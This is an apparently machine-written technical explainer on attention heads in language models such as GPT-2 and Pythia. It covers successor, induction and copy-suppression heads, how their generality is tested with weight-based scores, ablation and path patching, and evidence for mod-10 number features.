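# General-Purpose Attention Heads in Language Models: Successor, Copy-Suppression and Mover Heads, and How Their Generality Is Tested

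## What an attention head does, and four ways it can be general

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It carries information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still study, has 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which algorithms a trained network runs. Researchers in the field have described a few heads that each seem to perform one simple operation useful in many tasks. *Successor heads* raise the score of the next item in a sequence, so that "Monday" leads to "Tuesday". *Copy-suppression heads* lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat, and *mover heads* copy a word from earlier in the text into the prediction. Testing whether such heads are general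 requires some vocabulary and a little matrix arithmetic.

### The residual stream and the logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns each token into a vector, which in a small model is a list of several hundred numbers. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them in two steps. First its attention heads move information between positions, then its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately.

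Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each position the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it computes nothing itself. Whatever one layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

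The final vector is a sum, so we can calculate how much of a logit came from a particular head. The result is slightly approximate because layer norm, a rescaling step just before the unembedding, depends on the whole sum.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head does two separable things. At the position where the model is making a prediction, it forms a query vector from the residual stream, and at that position and every earlier one it forms a key vector. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each position, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

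$$A=\mathrm{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x)$$

Those weights are the head's attention, and the matrices that produce them make up its QK circuit. The head also forms a value vector at each position, averages these vectors weighted by attention, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. The product $W_{OV}=W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to something.

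The separation has an odd consequence, which Elhage and colleagues observed in small models. If a head attends to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because what it writes after attending to "keep" does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

Multiplying the OV circuit out from tokens to logits gives a table of the head's possible effects. Elhage and colleagues used $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ for models without MLPs. For ordinary models, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, put the first MLP layer in between:

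$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The effective embedding is the vector that comes out of the first MLP layer. McDougall and colleagues justify using it in place of the raw embedding with an experiment on GPT-2 small. When they deleted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, the loss on 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers did not need the raw embedding.

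Each column of this matrix stands for a token that the head might attend to, and each row for a token that the model might predict. A column therefore lists how much the head adds to each token's logit when it puts all its attention on that column's token.

A toy version shows how to read it. Take a model whose whole vocabulary is Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, in a week of three days, with only two numbers in its residual stream. Let the effective embeddings be (1, 0) for Monday, (0, 1) for Tuesday and (−1, −1) for Wednesday. Let the unembedding turn a stream vector (a, b) into a logit of 2a − b for Monday, 2b − a for Tuesday and −a − b for Wednesday. Finally, let the head's OV matrix turn (a, b) into (−b, a − b). If the head attends to Monday, it reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1), and the unembedding gives −1, 2 and −1. Doing the same for the other two days fills in the matrix:

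| Logit added to | Head attends to Monday | Head attends to Tuesday | Head attends to Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wednesday | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The largest number in every column is for the next day, so this is a successor head. If the text is "Wednesday Monday" and the attention scores are 0 for the first word and 2.2 for the second, softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The head combines the two columns using these weights, adding −0.7 to Monday, 1.7 to Tuesday and −1.0 to Wednesday. If the rest of the model gives the three days equal scores, this raises the probability of Tuesday from 33% to 86%.

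Replacing the OV matrix changes the type of head. If the head writes exactly what it reads, the matrix has 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so attending to a day raises that day's own logit. This is copying, the operation of a mover head. If the head writes the negative of what it reads, the diagonal becomes −2 and attending to a day lowers that day's logit, as in copy suppression. In real models, the types also differ in where they attend, which the OV matrix does not show.

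With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a real matrix of this kind has some 2.5 billion entries, so researchers reduce it to summary scores. Interpreting it also relies on the simplifying assumption that the attended position holds information only about its own token. By the later layers, other heads have usually added information from the surrounding text, so claims based on the weights need to be checked on real prompts.

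### A test case, and the tools for taking it apart

Most of the tools in this area come from work on one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from templates with random names, the mean difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

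GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of those sentences. The mean probability of the right name, out of the whole vocabulary, was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task because the model gets some prompts wrong, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The studies' figures differ at least partly because they define success differently, so "IOI performance" may not mean the same thing from one paper to another.

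Wang and colleagues looked for the model's *circuit* for IOI. They treated the model as a graph, with heads and other components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of that graph that accounts for the behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task.

Wang and colleagues switched components off by *mean ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Setting the output to zero had given noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters a lot. One name occurs twice in every IOI sentence, so averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved that information. They instead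 averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, which removed the information about repetition while preserving the grammar.

A head's *direct effect* is its effect on the logits that doesn't pass through other attention heads. Its *indirect effect* comes from changing the behaviour of later heads. *Path patching* separates the two. The researcher runs the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with different names, then reruns the original sentence with one head's output replaced by its output from the second version, but only along one chosen route. If the logit difference falls, that route contributed to it. Patching the route from a head straight to the logits measures its direct effect, and patching the route into another head's query shows whether the first head influences where the second one attends. Wang and colleagues used this method to trace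 the whole chain of heads backwards from the logits.

The *logit lens*, which Elhage and colleagues credit to the LessWrong user Nostalgebraist, is simpler. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, which gives a provisional prediction at that depth. This is useful when a later head responds to what earlier layers already predict.

With these tools Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. *Previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, and *induction heads* use that information to detect the repetition in a second way. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and write a signal that makes later heads attend less to both mentions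 of the name. *Name mover heads* then attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. *Backup name mover heads* do the same when researchers ablate the regular ones, and *negative name mover heads* lower the logits of the names they attend to.

With everything outside the circuit's 26 heads ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. If the model relies on spotting the duplicated name, an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" should confuse it. Adding such a sentence raised the share of cases where the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the share was 0.4% with an extra mention of John as a control. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found such examples without the circuit. However, a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model diverge by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference.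 The circuit is therefore a good but incomplete description of how the model does one task.

### Induction heads, the first claim of generality

Induction heads were known before the IOI work and were the first type for which researchers claimed a role well beyond any single task. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the logit of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the type by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make the test strict because the model cannot rely on what it has learned about which words usually go together.

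The simplest form of the mechanism uses two heads in different layers. A previous token head writes information about each token into the position after it. The induction head's query for the current A then matches the information at the position just after the earlier A, so the head attends to B. Olsson and colleagues also report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2 that copies a position and shifts it forward by one. Two heads can therefore pass the same behavioural test by different mechanisms, which complicates any claim that "the same" head appears in two models.

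Olsson and colleagues found evidence for a broad role by following 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models abruptly got better at using long contexts. Their advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 and stayed there. One-layer models showed no such jump, as expected if induction needs two heads in sequence. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction, the one-layer models improved too.

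They also found heads in a 40-layer model that pass the random-token test and do more abstract things. One follows a sentence across its English, French and German versions. Another reads lines of words labelled by category and puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The first head is a weak copier, with a copying score of 0.20 against 0.89 for a head that repeats text literally. These heads are also only a few selected examples.

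The evidence is strong for small models, where removing the heads destroyed most of the ability. Olsson and colleagues did no such ablations on their full-scale models, where the evidence is only that the heads and the ability appeared at about the same time. Something else that forms in the same period, such as a wider ability to chain heads together, could explain this equally well.

In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John", not as a prediction of the next word. A head can therefore pass the standard test for its type and still contribute something else to a particular task.

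### Four things "general-purpose" can mean

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, explain why it matters whether a model reuses heads across tasks. The IOI analysis took a team of researchers and many experiments to explain how 26 heads handle one kind of sentence. If the model handled every task in a different way, a complete list of its circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Circuit analysis is worthwhile only if the same parts recur, so that later tasks take less work to explain.

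Calling a head general-purpose can mean that one description covers what it does on ordinary text. A head that copies names in IOI sentences, which differ mainly in their names and the order of those names, might do something quite different in a news article or a piece of code. McDougall and colleagues claim this kind of generality for one head in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero).

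Generality can also mean that the same head does the same job in several tasks. Merullo and colleagues test this by comparing IOI with questions about the colours of objects on a table. This claim is about a particular head in a particular model, and finding that head at work in several tasks is informative only if the tasks differ enough.

In a third sense, a head is general if the same type of head appears in other models. Separately trained models have no individual heads in common, so this claim needs a definition of the type that applies to any model, like the random-token test. Gould and colleagues connect it to *universality*, the hypothesis that different networks form common internal representations, and they claim evidence only for a weak form of it. If large models share components with small ones, studying GPT-2 small is a reasonable way to learn about larger models. Otherwise,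 researchers need methods that work on the large models directly.

Finally, generality can mean that the type of head persists through training, so that a description of the finished model captures something stable. This is partly a question of why heads form, and McDougall and colleagues point out that the reason a head forms may not be its main use after training.

Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. McDougall and colleagues explain L10H7 in unusual detail but list transfer to other models as a limitation. Gould and colleagues find successor heads in models from 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters, but call those heads polysemantic, meaning they also perform unrelated operations.

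Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so researchers first use a score to pick out promising ones. They then test the four claims in order, starting with ordinary text and moving on to several tasks, other models and training, because they need to know what a head does before looking for the same operation elsewhere.

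## Finding candidate heads with a score: successor heads

To find the heads that continue sequences, Gould and colleagues start from the model's weights. They calculate what each head would write if it attended to "Monday", "seven" or "March", and count how often the next item in the sequence ranks highest. One alternative is to run the model on a lot of text and ablate each head in turn, but that is slow in a model with hundreds of heads, and the result depends on which text the researcher picked.

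### Eight lists and one score

The test uses eight lists of tokens with a natural order: numerals, number words ("one", "two"), ordinal words ("first", "second"), days of the week, abbreviated days ("Mon", "Tue"), months, abbreviated months and letters of the alphabet.

Gould and colleagues test each head on one token at a time. For "Monday", they take that token's column in the head's matrix of effects on the logits, which they calculate from the effective embeddings. They compare only the seven numbers in that column for the days of the week. If the number for "Tuesday" is the largest of the seven, the head passes the test for "Monday".

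The successor score is the share of tokens on which the head passes:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf{1}\Big[\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{u\in L(t)}\big(W_U W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)\big)_{u,t}=\mathrm{next}(t)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the set of test tokens, $L(t)$ is the list that token $t$ belongs to, and the bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. In the three-day week above, the toy successor head has a score of 1 and the toy copying head has a score of 0. Gould and colleagues call a head a successor head if it passes the test for more than half of the tokens.

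A score of one half is far above chance. A head that wrote random vectors would pick the right item from a list of seven about one time in seven, which gives roughly one success per list, and the same holds for lists of any length. Over all eight lists, which contain several hundred tokens, it would succeed about eight times.

The test is also lenient in that it compares the next item only with other items on the same list and ignores the size of the effect. A head passes on "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" by a trivial amount and the other days by slightly less, or if it lowers all seven days but lowers "Tuesday" the least. It can pass even if it raises some unrelated word far more than any day.

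### Which models have such heads

Gould and colleagues (ICLR 2024) found heads above the cut-off in GPT-2, Pythia and Meta's Llama-2, in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is a set of models of many sizes that the research group EleutherAI released for studies of this kind. Gould and colleagues plot the scores by model but do not list them.

The head they study most closely is L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B. Its score is eight times that of the model's next-best head, so by this measure the operation is concentrated in one head. GPT-2 Large is an exception to the general finding, since none of its heads succeeds on more than half the tokens.

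In GPT-2 small the best candidate is L9H1. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), which studies the circuits that continue sequences in language models, reports a score of 90.63% for this head on number words, against an average of 2.97% over all heads. When the head attends to a month, however, it appears to produce the next rank rather than the next month, as though "February" meant "second" and led to "third". A comparison restricted to months misses this because "third" isn't one of the candidates.

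Anthropic's interpretability team repeated the analysis in an 18-layer model and reported preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* (2024). They made the test harder by adding Roman numerals to the lists and requiring the next item to score higher than the other tokens from all the lists, so a head that turns "1" into "two" fails. The best head still passed on about 80% of the tokens and the second-best on about 60%.

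The mistakes followed a pattern. When the best head attended to "1", it scored "2" highest, but it also gave high scores to "two", "second", "February", "3" and "4". The second head's errors were mostly in a related category: it mapped numbers to other numbers, and days or months to other days or months. A head that had only memorised pairs of neighbouring tokens would not be expected to raise the score of "February" after "1".

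### Splitting a token into its place and its list

Gould and colleagues explain this by proposing that the effective embedding of a token such as "May" is the sum of two vectors. An *index* part represents the token's place in its sequence (fifth), and a *domain* part represents which sequence it belongs to (the months). "Fifth" would have the same index part but a different domain part.

This is testable because the parts should be interchangeable. Adding the index part of "fifth" to the domain part of "March" should give a vector close to the effective embedding of "May". Gould and colleagues looked for a linear map that extracts the index part of any token, leaving the rest as the domain part, and checked how well recombined vectors worked.

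Roman numerals are not on any of the eight lists, so they help test whether such a map has captured something abstract. The evidence is mixed. Gould and colleagues' successor decoding score, which concerns the next item, was 0.90 in general but only 0.125 on Roman numerals. The split describes the sequences on the eight lists well, but it is a much less reliable guide to how the head would increment a new sequence.

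The additive structure explains how a head with a single OV matrix can handle many sequences. The OV matrix is linear, so the head's effect on the logits is the effect of the index part plus the effect of the domain part. Suppose that the head attends to "fifth". Suppose too, with made-up numbers, that the index part adds 3 to the logit of whatever comes sixth on any list, and that the domain part adds 2 to every ordinal word:

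| Candidate | From the index part | From the domain part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sixth | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| six | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| June | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| fourth | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Sixth" scores highest because it is the only candidate that gets both amounts. Next come items in the right place on the wrong list, then items on the right list in the wrong place. The same two kinds of near miss appeared in Anthropic's model.

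Anthropic also found signs of the split without looking for it. The team stacked every head's table of effects on the ordinal tokens and applied independent component analysis, a statistical method that describes many datasets as mixtures of a few common patterns. One pattern was succession with some confusion between lists, so that "1" led to "2", "two" and "second". Another raised English numbers and numerals of every size almost equally, so it reflected which list a token belonged to but not its place in that list. The heads with the best weights-based scores also had the largest share of the succession pattern. Because the model and method were different, this supports the split better than another test on L12H0 would have.

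### The last digit

The index part has to represent a place in a sequence, such as fifth. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found that much of the information the head relies on is the remainder when the place is divided by 10. This remainder is 5 for the numerals 5, 15 and 25, and also for "fifth" and "May". Each remainder from 0 to 9 has its own direction in the vector space, called a *mod-10 feature*.

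They reached this conclusion in three ways. The first used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. When they applied it to the vectors for numerals, important features responded to numerals that end in the same digit.

The second was a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the remainder from a token's vector. Gould and colleagues fitted the probe to numerals and then tested it on 102 tokens that contain no digits. It gave the right remainder for 94 of them. Guessing would have got about ten right, so words and numerals must largely share the directions.

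They also found individual neurons in the first MLP layer whose activity rises and falls with a period of 10 as the numeral increases. This suggests that the features come from that layer, since its output is the effective embedding.

Later work gives a reason to trust the probe more than the periodic neurons. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treated each model's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 as a signal that varies with the number, and used a Fourier transform to find its periods. They found strong peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they tried, including large transformers, networks with other architectures and word vectors that predate transformers. The peaks appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

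A peak at period 10 shows that numbers with different last digits have different *average* vectors. It doesn't show that one can tell the last digit of a particular number. Fu and colleagues prove this with a construction that is easy to follow on small numbers. Write each number as its last digit $r$ plus ten times the remaining digits $m$, so that 13 has $r=3$ and $m=1$, and let the embedding be

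$$e(n)=A\,r+B\,m$$

With $A=1$ and $B=0.01$, the embedding of 13 is 3.01 and that of 4 is 4.00, so the last digits are easy to read off. With $B=1$, the numbers 4, 13, 22 and 31 all have the embedding 4, so no classifier can separate them. The average embedding for each last digit still goes up by exactly one with each step in that digit, so the peak at period 10 is as large as before.

This happens in trained networks too. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and fitted linear probes for the last digit, scored so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85, and a linear recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time, scored 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

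Their experiments also suggest why mod-10 features recur across architectures and sizes, as Gould and colleagues report. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn according to overall frequencies, the peaks survived but probe accuracy fell to chance. Swapping the numbers of one text with those of another, which breaks the link between numbers and the words around them, also made the probes much worse, as did limiting each sequence to one or two numbers, though the size of that last effect may differ. So a transformer learns usable last digits because numbers occur in regular patterns with words and other numbers in ordinary text, and models trained on similar text should learn similar features. The two sets of results don't correspond exactly, because these probes read raw token embeddings, whereas Gould and colleagues read the vectors one MLP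 layer later.

### How a linear head can add one

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) offers a fuller description of the same structure, in which a number's vector lies on a generalised helix. For a number $a$, the model of its residual stream is a matrix $C$ multiplied by a list of simple functions of $a$:

$$h_a=C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\big]^\top,\qquad T=2,5,10,100$$

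The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives the number's position on a circle, and that position repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps.

On the circle with period 10, adding one means turning by 36 degrees. On the circle with period 5 it means turning by 72 degrees. A rotation is a linear operation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta(a+1)\\ \sin\theta(a+1)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta a\\ \sin\theta a\end{pmatrix},\qquad \theta=\tfrac{2\pi}{T}$$

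The same matrix works for every $a$, so an OV matrix could increment every number by rotating each circle through a fixed angle. This shows that a linear head can increment numbers this way, but not that L12H0 does.

The helix also has a steadily growing entry and a circle of period 100, which the mod-10 features lack and which could hold information about the tens. A head needs that information to pass Gould and colleagues' score, which counts only 26 as correct after 25. A head that used only the fact that 25 ends in 5 would raise 6, 16, 26 and 36 equally.

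Not every ordered quantity looks like this. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied four of them in two of Google's Gemma-2 models and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B: how deeply a bracket is nested, how far a line of code is indented, a cell's position in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. For bracket depth and table columns, the average vectors for successive values lay along a single curve. For order of magnitude, the vectors needed four or five dimensions and showed no clear progression, though a linear probe could recover some of the information.

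They also scored each head by how much it rearranges these vectors when it forms its queries. No head was in the top 20 for all four tasks in any of the models. This counts against the idea that models have one general mechanism for all kinds of order, but not against successor heads, because the result concerns where heads attend and none of the tasks involves predicting a next item.

### Turning "fifth" into "seventh"

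A probe can find information in a vector that the head never uses. To check that L12H0 uses the mod-10 features, Gould and colleagues edited them. They took the effective embedding of "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the feature for 7:

$$E(\text{fifth})-f_5+f_7\approx E(\text{seventh})$$

They then passed the edited vector through the head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The head's top choice among the ordinal words was "eighth".

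With the made-up numbers from the table above, subtracting $f_5$ removes the 3 that "sixth", "six" and "June" had received, and adding $f_7$ gives 3 to "eighth", "eight" and "August" instead. The domain part still adds 2 to every ordinal word, so "eighth" ends with 5 and nothing else has more than 3. The edit changes the position but not the list, as it should if the head combines two separate parts.

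The scale of the inserted features affects the result. Gould and colleagues used them at their original size for most sequences but had to double them for the months of the year. With those settings, the edit gave the intended output in 89% of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

Both percentages cover only edits that raise the last digit, such as changing 23 to 27, with 28 as the intended output. Excluding the reverse edits, such as 27 to 23, leaves 45 of the 90 possible changes for the numerals 20 to 29.

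Gould and colleagues link the failures in the other direction to a *greater-than bias*. Besides raising the next item, the head favours items that come after the attended one over items that come before it. If the original token is 27, the head tends to disfavour 24 even after the last digit is edited, because the edit doesn't change the part of the vector responsible for the bias. Anthropic's replication found a similar asymmetry in its 18-layer model, where the best successor head almost always lowered the earlier items of the list it was attending to.

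The bias toward larger numbers probably helps with counting. If a head used only the last digit, it would score 0, 10, 20 and so on equally after 9, and the bias at least rules out 0. But the bias can't fully determine the tens digit, because after 25 it rules out 6 and 16 but not 36.

The edit failed on days of the week and letters of the alphabet. It may have failed on days because they run in a cycle of seven, so a remainder after division by 10 is an unnatural way to describe them. Fu and colleagues note that other researchers have found that models represent days and months with periodic structures of their own. The mod-10 account of L12H0 works well for numbers, about half the time for months, and not at all for days and letters. A single score over eight lists can therefore hide more than one mechanism, and the claim that the head increments ordered tokens is better supported as a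 description of what it does than of how it does it.

### What the cut-off and the pooling decide

The threshold of one half has no mathematical basis. GPT-2 Large has no successor heads by this rule, but its best head might pass on 45% of the tokens or on 5%, which would mean very different things. Several heads could also each handle a few of the lists and together do what L12H0 does alone, and a score computed for one head at a time would miss them.

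The gap between the best head's score and the next highest is often more informative than whether the best head passes the threshold. L12H0 scores eight times as high as the runner-up, which would be striking whether the threshold were 40% or 60%. In Anthropic's model, by contrast, the top two heads scored 80% and 60%, so a threshold of 70% would have reduced the number of successor heads found from several to one.

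Pooling all the tokens into one score also gives long lists more weight than short ones. There are only seven days of the week, so a head could fail on all of them and its score would barely drop. A head's performance can differ greatly between lists. GPT-2 small's L9H1 scores over 90% on number words but has no evident ability to name the next month. Claiming that a head increments ordered tokens in general therefore requires a separate score for each list.

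### Weights or attention

Reading the weights covers every token on every list, doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt, and can be done for all of a model's heads in one pass. But the calculation assumes that the head attends to the token in question. It could also miss a late head that increments what other components have added to the stream but does nothing sensible with the first-layer vector. Anthropic's team remarked that the method gave sensible results even for late heads, but a low score is still weaker evidence against a successor head than a high score is for one.

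The alternative is to look at attention patterns. When a model reads "Monday" and has to predict "Tuesday", the item to increment is the current token, so a successor head should attend from that position to itself. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, screened three models for this pattern. The paper attributes the criterion to Gould and colleagues, but they define successor heads by what the heads write. The screen picked out different kinds of heads in each model, and removing them often did little more damage than removing random heads from the same layers.

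Attention patterns alone are a poor way to identify successor heads, because many heads attend to the current token, and the pattern is the same whether they copy the token, suppress it or increment it. The terminology has also become looser. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in long texts, uses "successor-like" for heads that attend from a character to the separator just before it. The term there describes only the attention pattern and doesn't imply that the head increments anything.

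### From a high score to actual use

Anthropic's team gives several reasons why a head with a high score may still contribute nothing when the model continues a sequence. The head may not attend to the ordered tokens in practice, or its output may be too small to affect the prediction. The head may also influence later components in ways that are unrelated to succession and outweigh its direct effect.

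To find out, they ran their 18-layer model on whole sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", mean-ablated each head, and measured how much the logit of the correct next item changed. The three heads with the best scores from the weights ranked first, third and fifth among all heads on this measure. This is a good result for a score that involves no sequences, and it confirms that the model uses those heads for the operation their weights suggest.

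The heads in second and fourth place had low scores and sat in layers 3 and 5, well before the successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13. Anthropic's team suggests that they may help by changing where the later heads attend, or by providing input to the MLP layers. A score based on direct effects will always miss heads like these. If the team had looked only at the weights, they would have found the heads that write the next item but missed two of the five heads that matter most for getting it right.

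They also tried attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention instead of intervening on each head. It identified the same top head as the other methods, but overall agreement was low, which surprised the team. Researchers often use attribution patching on larger models, where ablating every head takes a lot of compute, and here it would have given a rather different list of candidates.

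Ablation on bare sequences is also the most favourable setting for a successor head, because the next item is the only thing to predict. Anthropic's team left open whether their heads help with numbered lists, years or a phrase like "the next day, Tuesday" in ordinary prose. Gould and colleagues examined L12H0 on ordinary text and found that it does other things besides incrementing.

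## Describing everything a head does: copy-suppression heads

As L12H0 shows, a head's high score for one operation doesn't establish how much of its behaviour that operation covers. McDougall and colleagues tried to determine this for L10H7 in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on OpenWebText, an open replication of its training data, and claim that throughout this text the head has one main role, which they call *copy suppression*.

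### Three steps, from "love" to "war"

A word that has appeared once in a document is likelier than usual to appear again, and language models learn to predict such repeats. At any particular position, though, the repeat may well be the wrong guess. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small favour "love" as the next word, while the right answer is "war". L10H7 corrects this in three steps:

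1. *Prior copying.* Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context. Here they add a vector to the residual stream at "and" that raises the logit of "love".
2. *Attention.* The head's query at "and" contains that prediction, and the head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. *Suppression.* The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

When the head lowers the logit of "love", softmax redistributes the lost probability among all the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. "War" therefore gains the most if it was already the most likely of them, and the head needs no information about "war" to cause this.

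To check whether this happens in real text, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head's effect on the output and ranked completions by how much the model's loss rose. They sampled from the top 5%, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit. They counted a completion as copy suppression if a token from the context met three conditions, one for each step. The token had to be among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input, according to the logit lens. It also had to be one of the two tokens that the head attended to most, and one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

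In the sample, 80% of completions met all three conditions. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the model's prediction of "Adobe", and the text continues with "passwords". However, the sample includes only the completions where the head helps most, which supply half of its benefit. It leaves out those where the head helps less and all those where it makes the prediction worse.

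They also compared the routes by which the head affects the loss and found that most of the effect goes directly to the logits rather than through later components. An account of what the head writes to the logits should therefore cover most of what it does.

### What the head writes

The next two tests are based on the weights, like Gould and colleagues' analysis of successor heads. For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues used the effective embeddings to calculate the full matrix of effects on the logits. A copy-suppressing head should have strongly negative values on the diagonal.

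The diagonal entry was among the ten most negative of about 50,000 in its column for 84.70% of GPT-2 small's vocabulary, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. This is a much more demanding test than the successor score, which compared "Tuesday" only with the other days of the week.

The pattern also holds in running text. The test covered every pair of positions in a sample of OpenWebText where the head put more than 10% of its attention on the earlier token. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten that the head's resulting output lowered most.

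Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "that", "the" and "in". The head also often lowers a variant of the attended token more than the token itself. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most lowered tokens but wasn't the most lowered. In 90% of those cases, the most lowered token was a variant of the same word, such as a plural, a capitalised form or another verb form. For example, after "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully", the head attends to "Wrap" and lowers "wrapping", and the text continues with "sealing".

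The head can lower a related token more than the attended token itself, partly because similar words have similar vectors. But the average cosine similarity between the two tokens' vectors was only 0.52, where 1 means the same direction. McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that "semantic copy suppression" is a better name for the operation.

### When it attends

The second step says that the head attends to whatever the model is about to predict. A prediction is a direction in the residual stream. If the stream contains a large component along the unembedding vector of "love", the model's provisional prediction is "love". So McDougall and colleagues used the unembedding vector of each token as the head's query and the effective embedding of each token as its key, which gives a second matrix over the vocabulary:

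$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$$

Each row stands for a token the model is predicting, and each column for a token the head might attend to. For 95.72% of tokens, the largest number in the row was on the diagonal. For example, if the model is predicting only "love", the head's best match in the whole vocabulary is "love".

The three-day model from the first section shows both steps together. Let $W_{QK}$ be the identity matrix, so that each score is the dot product of query and key, and let the head write the negative of what it reads. The text is "Tuesday Monday", and earlier layers predict "Tuesday", so the query is Tuesday's unembedding vector, (−1, 2). The key of "Tuesday" is (0, 1), which gives a score of 2, and the key of "Monday" is (1, 0), which gives −1. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The head then adds about −1.9 to Tuesday's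 logit, 0.9 to Monday's and 1.0 to Wednesday's.

The toy model also shows a problem with the test. If the query is Tuesday's effective embedding, (0, 1), the head again attends most to "Tuesday". A head that only looks for an earlier copy of the *current* token would therefore also pass the test, because that token's effective embedding resembles its unembedding vector. This is a real risk in GPT-2 small, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens.

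McDougall and colleagues controlled for it by repeating the calculation with effective embeddings as the queries. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower in their rows, so L10H7 responds specifically to predictions. In contrast, L3H0, a duplicate token head, matched much better when the query was an effective embedding, as expected of a head that looks for repeats of the current token.

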